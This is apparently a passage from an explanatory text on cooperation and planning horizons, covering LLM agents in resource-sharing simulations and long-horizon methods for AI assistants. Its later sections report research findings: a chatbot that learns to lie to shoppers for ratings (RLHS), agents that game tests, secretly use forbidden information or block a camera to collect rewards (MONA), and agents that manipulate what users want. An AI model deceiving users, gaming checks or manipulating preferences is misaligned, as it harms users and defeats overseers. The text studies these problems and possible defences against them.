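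Training is often more stable if the agent rescales its returns to a standard size, as Altmann and colleagues did. With separate critics, the designer should combine the advantages before rescaling. If the partner's advantages vary ten times as much as the agent's own, rescaling each separately reduces the partner's relative weight to a tenth of what the designer chose.

The choice of training partners also affects what the agent learns, as the collapse into defection in Weis and colleagues' experiments shows. A helper that trains with only one partner may learn habits that work only with that partner, so the designer can vary the partners. The designer can also save copies of the policy during training, since the agents in Harvest often found a sustainable policy and then lost it.

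## Getting language-model agents to preserve a shared resource

An agent built on a large language model needs no training in a new environment. The designer describes the situation in words, the language model replies with an action, and a program carries it out. Researchers have used groups of such agents to test whether general knowledge about overfishing or power cuts is enough for them to preserve a resource they all need.

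### A lake with five boats

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of the same language model share a common-pool resource. In its best-known version, the agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches privately and at the same time. The catches then become public, and the agents discuss them. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. A run lasts at most twelve months.

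Because the fish double, the largest catch that keeps the stock steady is half of what is in the lake. With a full lake, that is 50 tons, or 10 for each agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, they take 60 together, the remaining 40 double to 80, and the sustainable catch falls to 8 tons each. If each takes 12 again, only 20 tons remain, which double to 40. That is not enough for another catch of 60 in the third month.

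The table shows what happens if every agent repeats the same catch each month until the fish run out:

| Catch per agent | Fish in the lake at the start of months 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Total per agent over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 120 tons |
| 11 tons | 100, 90, 70, 30 | 39 tons |
| 12 tons | 100, 80, 40, 0 | 32 tons |
| 15 tons | 100, 50, 0, 0 | 25 tons |
| 20 tons | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 20 tons |

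Catching one extra ton a month reduces each agent's yearly catch by two thirds. A catch of 20 tons each leaves no fish to reproduce, though it may seem fair because it is an equal share of what is in the lake.

Foresight alone doesn't remove the temptation to take more. If one agent takes 15 tons while the other four take 10 each, the lake recovers only to 90 tons. To refill it, all five agents must cut their next catch to 8 tons each. The greedy agent has then gained 5 tons and lost 2, while the other four have lost 8 between them. A selfish agent that foresees all this still gains 3 tons overall, unless the others react by fishing more or refusing to share the cut. If they don't react in these ways, the agent prefers restraint only when its welfare weight w is above 3/8.

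### How the groups did in 2024 and 2025

Piatti and colleagues also ran the same mathematics as a shared pasture and a polluted river. They tested each language model in five runs of each of the three versions. The total in the last column is in units of the resource, and 120 is the amount that steady use of a full stock would yield:

| Language model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Total per agent |
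|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 of 15 | 1.0 | 20 |

The best survival rate was 53%. Most of the other language models used up the resource in the first month or two, though some shared it almost equally while doing so. Claude-3 Haiku's groups never got past the first month. It still scored 91 out of 100 for equality, close to GPT-4o's 94, so a designer who measured only fairness would have rated the two models about the same.

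Conversation helped agents preserve the resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions, the four best language models overused it by 22% more. In most discussions, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one, but a selfish newcomer could disrupt such agreements. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to agree on how to share before a newcomer arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average total per agent from 66 to 35. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first but reduced it after the others objected.

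Separate tests suggest that many of the language models could not work out the consequences of their choices. When asked to choose a catch alone, none chose a sustainable amount more than about 30% of the time. Accuracy on this test strongly predicted survival in the full simulation (R² = 0.92). But this correlation is across different language models, and a more capable model is probably better at arithmetic, negotiation and everything else, so it doesn't show that teaching a weak model to calculate the right catch would be enough to preserve the resource.

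A year later, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and again found that large models could sustain the stock while small ones could not. They ran each original set-up only three times, which is too few to measure survival rates precisely. A group with an even chance of surviving each run would survive all three one time in eight. They also put DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in one lake, and found that a strong model could lead a weaker one to behave similarly. If that holds more widely, a designer may not need to use the most capable model for every agent.

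### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Piatti and colleagues tried to make later consequences more obvious by adding one sentence to each agent's memory. The sentence is based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Each agent reads that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than the current sustainable amount, which is given as a number.

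Groups with this sentence survived four months longer on average, excluding cases that already lasted all twelve months. Each agent's total rose by 29 units, about a quarter of the possible 120. Curvo and colleagues likewise found that small language models collapsed without the sentence, while large ones could do well either way.

The sentence gives the agents a number they would otherwise have to calculate, so the result doesn't show that moral reasoning made them look further ahead. An agent could treat the number as a recommended limit without thinking about the future at all. To find out which part matters, a researcher could give one group of agents the number without the moral framing and another the question without the number. For a designer who only wants the fish to survive, supplying the number is a sensible precaution either way, if somebody knows how fast the resource regrows.

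### Telling agents how much the future counts

A designer can also write a discount factor into the instructions. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, using a donation game between self-interested agents. The game has no resource that regrows, but it tests whether language models respond to the value of later rewards.

In each round, a donor decides whether to give up c so that a recipient gains b. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, but it can send a public message about what the donor did, in a tone that ranges from praise to harsh criticism. In the next round the donor becomes a recipient, and its new partner may have read that message. If future donors refuse to help anyone who has refused before, cooperation can be stable when γ is at least c/b, the same threshold as for grim trigger in the repeated donation game.

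With γ = 0.99 and no fixed end to the game, gossip changed the agents' behaviour a great deal:

| Language model | Donations without gossip | Donations with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues classify the first four as reasoning models and the last two as chat models. Without gossip, a selfish agent has nothing to gain by giving, however patient it is, and the reasoning models never gave. Even with gossip, they mostly refused to give when they knew how many rounds the game would last, because giving in the last round can't earn a later reward. Some chat models kept giving in such games although it didn't benefit them.

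When Zhu and colleagues varied the discount factor γ, cooperation generally rose with it, especially among the reasoning models. Some of these models included γ when they compared immediate and later gains in their written reflections. So at least some language models can adjust to a stated horizon. But a high γ doesn't change the agent's motive, so the agent would stop cooperating if the gossip stopped.

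The reported scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor, so the agents were responding to a description of a long future rather than to experience of one. Such a description is an easy way to influence a language model, but an agent that responds well to a stated discount factor may still fail to notice a slow decline that nobody has pointed out.

### Draining an energy reserve

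*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with newer language models: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. In each run, four copies of one model manage four households that share an energy reserve. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small versions of larger models, so stronger models may behave differently.

Each household generates 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare energy by day and needs 10 kWh at night. It can store its daytime energy in a private battery or add it to the reserve. At night it can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, then use its battery, then request energy from the reserve. If it keeps all its daytime energy, it is 2.75 kWh short each night, and the four households together are 11 kWh short. The electricity grid covers any remaining shortfall at a high price.

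The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts with 30. Each day, a reserve containing S kWh gains

r · S · (1 − S/K)

where K is its capacity and r is the renewal rate. Renewal is fastest when the reserve is half full, and it stops when the reserve is empty. Heavy use also slowly reduces K.

Each agent's instructions are to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasts. They include a warning that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity "for everyone, including you", but no request to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents cannot talk to each other or see what the others have taken. Each run lasts 24 rounds, but the agents are not told this.

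Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the demand at 11 kWh and changed only the renewal rate. They measured the result by the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level. A gap of 0 means that the reserve never closed a round less than half full, and a gap of 1 would mean that it was always empty. They ran each condition ten times per language model:

| Demand divided by fastest renewal | Fastest renewal per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
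|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (abundance) | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 (exact balance) | 11.00 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 (scarcity) | 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 (higher scarcity) | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three did well when renewal could cover the demand but drained the reserve when it could not. At the highest scarcity, the reserve ended up practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. The agents themselves bore the consequences later, buying at least 93% of their grid energy in rounds 13 to 24.

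They could have avoided it. At the highest scarcity, renewal falls short of demand by less than 2 kWh a round, or slightly more once wear has reduced the capacity. If each household had switched off about half a kWh of its flexible demand every night, the reserve would have stayed about half full. Once the reserve is empty, each household is short of the full 2.75 kWh every night. Over 24 rounds, a household gives up at most about 13 kWh through restraint, but loses about 28 kWh if the reserve is drained.

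Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used a computer search to confirm that a sustaining policy existed. They gave a single planner the goal of serving all four households and a discount factor of 0.95, and let it choose fixed fractions to contribute, switch off and request. The planner kept the gap at 0 in every condition in the table. One working policy is enough to show that depletion was avoidable, though the search does not prove that the planner's policy was the best one.

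### Were the agents short-sighted?

To find out why the agents failed, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four households would do if each looked after only its own supply. These selfish households preserved the reserve when γ was 0.94 or above. When γ was 0.90, they drained it, leaving gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarcity conditions. The language models' gaps lay between 0 and these values, with Grok's almost equal to those of the selfish households. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore describe the failure as a horizon mismatch, meaning that the agents acted as if later service counted for less than their instructions implied. They add that this describes the group's behaviour and does not measure a discount factor inside the language model.

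The published equations suggest a simpler description of Grok's behaviour, in which every household keeps all its daytime energy, switches nothing off and requests its whole shortage every night. Under this rule, the equations give gaps of about 0.36 and 0.58, matching those of both Grok and the selfish households with γ = 0.90. At the highest scarcity, the rule empties the reserve in round 14, close to the average of 14.3 for Grok's groups.

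A household with γ = 0 would follow the same rule, because a request has no downside for it tonight. Once an agent requests everything it needs, making it less patient cannot increase the request. The match with γ = 0.90 therefore cannot show that Grok's agents valued the future at 90%, since they may not have valued it at all. The rule also explains their success in the easier conditions, where the resource renews fast enough to cover every request.

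Another test makes a single discount factor even less plausible. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues sped up renewal and raised demand, keeping their ratio at 1.2. Selfish households with γ = 0.90 would have left a gap of 0.193, but the language models left gaps of 0.63 to 0.72. GPT's agents looked slightly more patient than γ = 0.90 in the main experiment but much less patient in this one.

By the same calculation, the reserve can meet every request in full for the first 13 rounds at the highest scarcity, so a group that looked fewer than 14 rounds ahead would see no reason to save at the start. It could still notice the danger later and stop the decline. But if it waited until after round 12, each household would have to cut its use by about 1.4 kWh a night instead of half a kWh, and the reserve would remain low.

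### Other reasons for draining a resource

Selfishness was part of the instructions, so it could explain the loss of the reserve instead of short-sightedness. The selfish households with γ = 0.95 preserved the reserve, which suggests that selfishness alone did not cause the loss. However, the search considered only households that use the same fractions every night, and it stopped when it found no change that would improve any household's result by more than about 5%. A selfish agent with more flexible policies might still benefit from taking more.

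Concern for the others would also have helped. With a discount factor of γ = 0.90, four selfish households drain the reserve, but a planner that counts all four households' welfare preserves it. Each selfish household ignores three quarters of the loss its withdrawals cause. The designer could therefore correct this failure by making the agents more patient or by making them care about each other. But concern would not be enough if the agents considered only the current night, because nobody loses anything that night when the reserve can meet every request.

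Poor arithmetic may also have contributed. The agents received the expected renewal for the coming day, but not the sustainable level or the fact that renewal is fastest at half capacity. An agent could care about round 20 and still misjudge when the reserve would run out. At the highest scarcity, greater reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102, while GPT's and Grok's did not clearly change. Gemini's agents seem to have had the information they needed but not used it at the lower setting. For the other two, either extra reasoning did not lead them to the relevant calculation or calculation was not the problem.

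Distrust is harder to rule out. An agent that expects the other three to empty the reserve has little reason to hold back, even if it is patient and calculates correctly. The households could not make promises or see who had taken what. Removing conversation increased overuse in the fishery, so communication might have helped the households too, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not test this.

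Unequal power cannot explain the energy results, because all four households had the same equipment and needs, and a shortage reduced everyone's request by the same proportion. Real users of a shared resource often differ in all these respects. For example, a farmer upstream can take water before it reaches anyone downstream, and has less to fear from a shortage.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that planning too little, misunderstanding how the resource renews, or failing to coordinate could each have produced the pattern they observed. Their results show that the groups reduced their own later supply when they could have avoided it, but not which of these causes was responsible.

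### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

The fishery shows why one explanation is so hard to separate from another. Taking 15 tons instead of 10 gains an agent 5 tons now. If everyone shares the repair, it costs the agent 2 tons next month and the others 8. With a welfare weight w and a discount factor γ, the agent should hold back only if

γ(2 + 8w) > 5

A patient but selfish agent (γ = 1, w = 0) takes the extra fish, and so does a caring but short-sighted one (γ = 0, w = 1). An agent with w = 1 and γ = 0.6 leaves it, but might take it by mistake. A researcher who sees only the catch can't tell which of these agents took the fish.

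Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate such explanations by varying the choices. They tested three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) in 500 versions of each of three social dilemmas, one of which was a common-pool resource that could collapse. The model played one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it knew in advance, so it did not need to guess whether the partner would cooperate.

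Abels and colleagues then fitted two sets of parameters to the choices. The first describes what the agent values: its own payoff, the partner's payoff, equality and the environment. The second describes how it decides, including its discount factor, how often it looks only one step ahead, how reliably it picks the better option, whether it tends to repeat choices and how often it chooses at random. Short-sightedness can be distinguished from selfishness because an agent that looks one step ahead half the time chooses differently in short and long games, while a selfish agent with full foresight keeps more for itself even when only one round remains.

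Estimating the agents' preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than estimating only their preferences and assuming that they planned perfectly. Estimates from one game also helped to predict choices in the others. Both therefore seem to matter, although Abels and colleagues don't claim that their way of dividing behaviour between the two is the only one possible.

Their clearest evidence that short-sightedness isn't the whole explanation is that even in final rounds, when there was no future to neglect, the language models earned more for themselves than their estimated preferences predicted. The researchers estimated these preferences from 15 tests outside the games, ten established and five new. In the tests, all three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and another person's, and a high weight to the environment, but their choices in the games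 implied almost no weight on the partner's payoff.

A longer planning horizon cannot close that gap. If a language model says it cares about others and a designer then improves only its foresight, the agent may plan further ahead but still act in its own interest. The result doesn't settle what went wrong in the energy reserve, where the language models, instructions and length of play were all different, but it does make selfish aims a more plausible alternative to the explanation that the agents planned too few steps ahead.

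Instructions can change these preferences, but more in some settings than in others. Abels and colleagues also gave the language models personas describing what to value. Agents told to value only the environment had estimated environmental weights of 0.88 and 0.99 out of 1 in two of the games, but averaged only 0.42 in the common-pool resource game. The drop may be partly due to the game itself, where protecting the stock can also raise the agent's own earnings, which makes the two motives harder to tell apart. Even so, a designer can't assume that an instruction to protect a shared resource will work just because it worked in another dilemma.

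## Planning for people whose wellbeing changes slowly

A simulated lake or energy reserve responds to overuse within a few rounds, and researchers can run the simulation as often as they like. People usually respond more slowly. A phone reminder to exercise may work for two weeks and then become annoying, and someone who buys a television on bad advice may not notice the mistake until the television arrives. An agent that helps people therefore gets little evidence about the later effects of its actions, and it cannot repeat one person's year thousands of times to collect more.

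### When reminders wear people out

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. Five times a day, it decides whether to send a suggestion that suits the person's current situation. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm that makes this decision in a 90-day trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure.

The algorithm's reward is the logarithm of the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes. An algorithm that considered only this reward would tend to send too many suggestions. In an earlier 42-day trial with 37 inactive adults, the suggestions lost their effect over time. People who had recently received many suggestions responded less to the next one, and their later step counts tended to be lower too.

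Planning over a long horizon would account for this burden, but the trial has only 450 decisions per person to learn from. Step counts are noisy, and people may give up on an app that takes weeks to become useful. With so little data, a discount factor close to 1 would make learning slow and unreliable, which is the usual trade-off between horizon and model error.

Liao and colleagues therefore limited the learning to short-term effects and added a correction for later burden. The algorithm learns how much a suggestion changes a person's step count over the next half-hour in each situation. It then compares this gain with an estimate of how much the suggestion will reduce later rewards.

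That estimate depends on a single number, the "dosage" X, which is a fading count of recent suggestions:

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.95Xₜ + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision

Xₜ₊₁ = 0.95Xₜ if it has not

A suggestion loses half its weight in about 14 decisions, or nearly three days. Every night, the algorithm solves a small Markov decision process to predict the rewards that follow from each dosage. This model assumes that a suggestion affects later days only through X, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn how the rest of the person's situation changes.

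For example, suppose a suggestion would raise the immediate reward by 0.3 and reduce later rewards by 0.1 at a low dosage or 0.4 at a high one. The algorithm favours sending it only at the low dosage, whereas a myopic algorithm would favour sending it in both cases. Because the gain is uncertain, the app sends the suggestion with a probability equal to the estimated chance that the gain exceeds the later loss. It keeps this probability between 10% and 80% so that it continues to learn.

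Liao and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations built from the earlier trial. It earned more total reward than a myopic algorithm for 29 of the 37 simulated participants. Its average advantage was about 30 over 450 decisions, or 0.07 per decision, which means roughly 7% more steps in each half-hour if the reward is the natural logarithm of the step count. The test favoured the new algorithm because the simulated people became tired according to the same dosage formula built into it. It also estimated the immediate effect of a suggestion more robustly than the myopic one, so the correction for burden may explain only part of the gain.

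The correction also accounts for only the near future. The researchers tried discount factors from 0 to 0.95, and γ = 0.9 worked best in all three rounds of tuning. With five decisions a day, its effective horizon is two days. The correction can reduce an overload of messages this week, but it gives almost no weight to fatigue next month.

In a pilot with eight people, the average number of steps in the half-hour after each decision rose from 288 in the first week, when the app sent no suggestions, to 413 afterwards. Seven of the eight walked more. The pilot had no control group, and participants also received other prompts, so it cannot show whether the correction helped.

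Two participants revealed weaknesses in the algorithm. One stopped responding well around 10 July, but the app did not start sending fewer suggestions until about 16 July. The other showed no sign of benefiting, yet the app kept sending suggestions with a probability of 20% to 40%. The researchers began revising the algorithm to respond faster to burden and to send fewer suggestions when it had little evidence of benefit.

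Later versions could learn only a limited amount from earlier participants. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) reports that the participants, technology and messages changed over four deployments of HeartSteps. A measure of burden that fits one group may not fit the next.

Another way to deal with slow effects is to make each action cover a longer period. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's whole distribution of daily steps over a period as one action, and relates it to measures of heart and metabolic health. The health result then follows one long action instead of hundreds of short ones. But the method learns from existing records, so it has to separate the benefits of walking from the tendency of ill people to walk less.

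### Scoring a reply by the rest of the conversation

Assistants built on language models face a similar choice between immediate and later results. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people rate highly. The rating usually covers a single reply, so a complete-looking answer can get a higher rating than a question that would have led to a better answer two turns later.

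*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by simulating what follows it. A second language model plays a user with a goal that the assistant has to discover, and the two continue the conversation for up to a set number of turns. The whole conversation's score is its success at the task plus a third language model's rating of how engaging it was, minus a penalty for length. The reward for the original reply is the average score over several simulated continuations.

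In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained assistant writes it at once, guessing that the user wants punctuation and common words removed. An assistant trained with CollabLLM first asks what the user wants. A judge that considers only the immediate reply prefers the program, but the question scores higher when the conversation that follows is simulated, because the user's answer leads to a correct program.

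The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, and compared it with the original model and with the original model instructed to ask questions. The table gives the results for their most thoroughly trained version on three tasks:

| Assistant | Similarity to the intended document (BLEU score) | Programs that passed the tests | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
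| Instructed to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained on simulated conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of foresight more directly on the document task by keeping the parts of the score the same and changing only the number of later turns they simulated. Training with one to three later turns produced better documents and more efficient conversations than training with none. Wu and colleagues recommend two turns as a compromise between quality and computing time.

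The same language model played the user in training and in these tests, so the assistant may have learned habits that suit that simulated user in particular. As an independent check, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced time spent by 10.4%.

Training also made the assistant ask some unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Testing with a simulated user who never loses patience would not show how much this annoys people.

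Conversations in the user study lasted about 28 minutes on average. The results therefore support looking a few turns ahead to finish a task, but they do not measure effects on the user's life. A student might get a better essay in less time but learn less about writing, and CollabLLM's reward would not include that loss.

### Asking for the rating after the outcome

Looking further ahead doesn't help if the person who judges the result has been misled. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. If the chatbot admits this, the customer leaves with nothing. If it claims that one does, the customer buys that television and gives the chatbot a high rating, because the disappointment comes later. An agent that learns from ratings given at the end of the conversation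 therefore has a reason to lie.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the customer decides after the conversation and what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks 8K. The evaluator gives a rating only after learning this outcome. The chatbot's claims can still influence what the customer buys, but not whether the product meets the requirement.

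In the main experiments, another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the outcome and gave the rating. Liang and colleagues separately scored each purchase by its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable option was available for $400 scored 0.8. Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised its ratings but pushed the true value below 0, while training it on ratings given after the outcome raised both.

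They then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people, who shopped for products with assigned requirements. Participants rated the chatbot twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Those who had bought something could then keep it or return it, which the researchers used to measure regret:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | True value | Regret rate |
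|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The study is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters when users cannot check a claim themselves. It is weaker evidence about slow changes in wellbeing, because participants learned the outcome in the same session and the requirements were not their own.

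The method is also limited by its simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no reason to deceive customers, because the errors don't depend on what it tells them. But if the simulation never includes a television that breaks after a year, the chatbot will not learn to warn customers about it. The researchers also acknowledge that one simulated outcome may be too simple for a process with many stages, such as recovering from an illness.

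To check such simulations, designers need records of what happened to real people over months. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a large collection of such records that would link people's feelings, beliefs and goals to their actions and the results. Even with good records, designers would face the harder problem that the agent's help may have changed what people want.

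### When the agent can change what a person wants

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to keep her on a healthy diet and to refuse any later request for fast food. If its reward is her future satisfaction, the assistant may earn more reward by soothing her health worries than by helping her eat well. Alice would end up satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this case to ask which of a person's preferences an agent should serve when it can influence those preferences.

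The model is a Markov decision process in which the person's reward function can also change. In a simple example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob dislikes them and values being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. If the agent stops, he returns to his original views.

Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to Bob while he holds his original views. An agent that adds up his ratings as he gives them then compares these totals:

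| Steps counted | Show a conspiracy theory at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

A myopic agent leaves Bob alone, but an agent that looks three or more steps ahead turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If planning has no fixed end and future rewards are discounted, the agent scores higher by influencing him whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5. The agent already predicts perfectly and counts only Bob's welfare, so better prediction or more concern for his ratings wouldn't stop it.

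The totals also depend on which of Bob's preferences are used. Ten conspiracy theories are worth −1,000 by his original preferences and +1,000 by the preferences he has at the end. We can't tell from the numbers alone which preferences are right, because the same numbers would fit a person who hates exercise at first and then comes to love it. Most people would approve of the agent's influence in that case.

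Carroll and colleagues study a class of problems in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and the change between them is irreversible. They prove that an agent with a long enough planning horizon always has an incentive to influence the person if the person's average rating would be higher after the change. A longer horizon also gives the agent time for influence that takes many steps, such as gradually isolating someone from friends who disagree.

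Shortening the horizon doesn't solve the problem, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, attracts more clicks today but makes people trust the service less later. A myopic recommender keeps choosing it, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

A service that could do both kinds of harm might have no safe horizon. Suppose the loss of trust begins three steps after the clickbait. An agent that counts up to three steps considers only the extra clicks, so it chooses clickbait. An agent that counts three or more steps has a reason to influence Bob.

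Letting a different version of the person judge causes other problems. If only the original preferences count, an agent may hold people to views they would have outgrown, or pursue an old ambition at their expense. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest wish is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although his later self values every step at −10.

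A more cautious rule allows a plan only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. This rules out influencing Bob, but it would also stop an agent from helping the person who hates exercise now but would love it later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many cases.

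The objection also applies to the hindsight ratings in RLHS. A chatbot cannot give a television 8K resolution, but it might convince a customer that resolution doesn't matter, and the customer could then be satisfied with the wrong product. The experiments did not allow for this, because the customers' requirements were fixed. The objection applies less to HeartSteps, because it measures steps instead of satisfaction.

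### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

One reply is to take long-range planning away from the learning agent and give it to an overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this for agents that may find ways to earn a high reward that their designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

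r_now + r_approval

Here r_now is the immediate reward, and r_approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a team or another program. The agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive at later steps.

When a myopic agent is choosing between a hot meal and a stove repair, for instance, an overseer can add the repair's later benefit of 1.8 units as approval. The agent then prefers the repair to the meal, which is worth 1. With Bob, the agent loses 100 by showing him the first conspiracy theory and gains nothing from his later enthusiasm, unless the overseer approves of converting him.

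Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so that a poor program could pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. Both methods used the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary training let the reward for the program influence how the model learned to write tests, so the easy tests came from learning to plan ahead.

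In a second two-step task, ordinary training produced agents that secretly used information they were supposed to ignore, and MONA did not.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, where an agent had to push one into a hole. A camera ended the task when it recorded a box going in. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that they could push both in and collect the reward twice. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon did the intended task. As the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to perform well but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

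An agent trained with MONA misses any good strategy that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 with the help of a move that experts first took for a mistake. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. Farquhar and colleagues thought this loss outweighed the method's benefits for the systems of early 2025, and intended the method for more capable ones.

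The approval must also be based on a forecast, not on what happened. When the researchers calculated approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, the agent learned to steer the copy, and the reward hacking returned.

MONA and RLHS protect against different kinds of manipulation, though they seem to contradict each other because RLHS replaces forecasts with outcomes. A shopping chatbot can easily mislead a customer about how a purchase will turn out, but it cannot change the product, so the outcome is the more reliable evidence. An assistant that talks to someone every day for a year can influence the outcome, including what the person wants, so an independent forecast may be safer. MONA's overseer also doesn't have to be the customer. Someone with the product's specifications could recognise the false claim about 8K before anybody bought the television.

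MONA does not prevent manipulation that works in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it can't stop a chatbot from flattering users if each flattering reply earns a high reward. If clickbait earns 3 more units of immediate reward than an honest headline, the overseer's approval of the clickbait has to be at least 3 units lower to discourage it. The designer could instead train the agent on approval alone, but the agent would still have a reason to make its actions look good to the overseer.

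The overseer also has to decide which version of Bob counts, so MONA does not settle the question Carroll and colleagues raise. It moves the decision from the training process to someone who can explain it and be held responsible for it.

When wellbeing changes slowly, the greatest difficulty is that the overseer may not know the later effects either. An overseer who doesn't know about a drug's late side effects will approve of it, and the agent will recommend it every time. An agent that learned from long-term outcomes might eventually discover the harm, but only after many patients had suffered it.

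A partial solution may come from HeartSteps, whose algorithm also adds an estimate of later effects to the immediate gain. The first version of that estimate comes entirely from the earlier trial, in which the app sent suggestions at random with a fixed probability of 30%, so no agent could have steered the results to earn more reward. An overseer could use evidence from similar trials to decide what to approve. But the overseer could foresee effects only as far ahead as those trials had followed their participants, and a 42-day trial cannot reveal harm that starts in the third month.

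## Testing whether a policy sustains the other agents

A test of an artificial helper, like a 42-day trial, can end before the harm begins. It can also give a misleading result because the task was impossible, every partner was friendly, or a death didn't show in the average. The steps below deal with these problems in the order a tester meets them.

### Showing that success is possible

An agent's failure to keep everyone alive is evidence about its foresight or concern only if some policy could have succeeded. The tester therefore starts by finding a policy that works, as the energy study did with its single planner. Garrido-Merchán recommends a similar comparison because selfish learners can reach a poor outcome even when their training has worked perfectly. Without a planner's result, a tester may wrongly blame the training method for that outcome.

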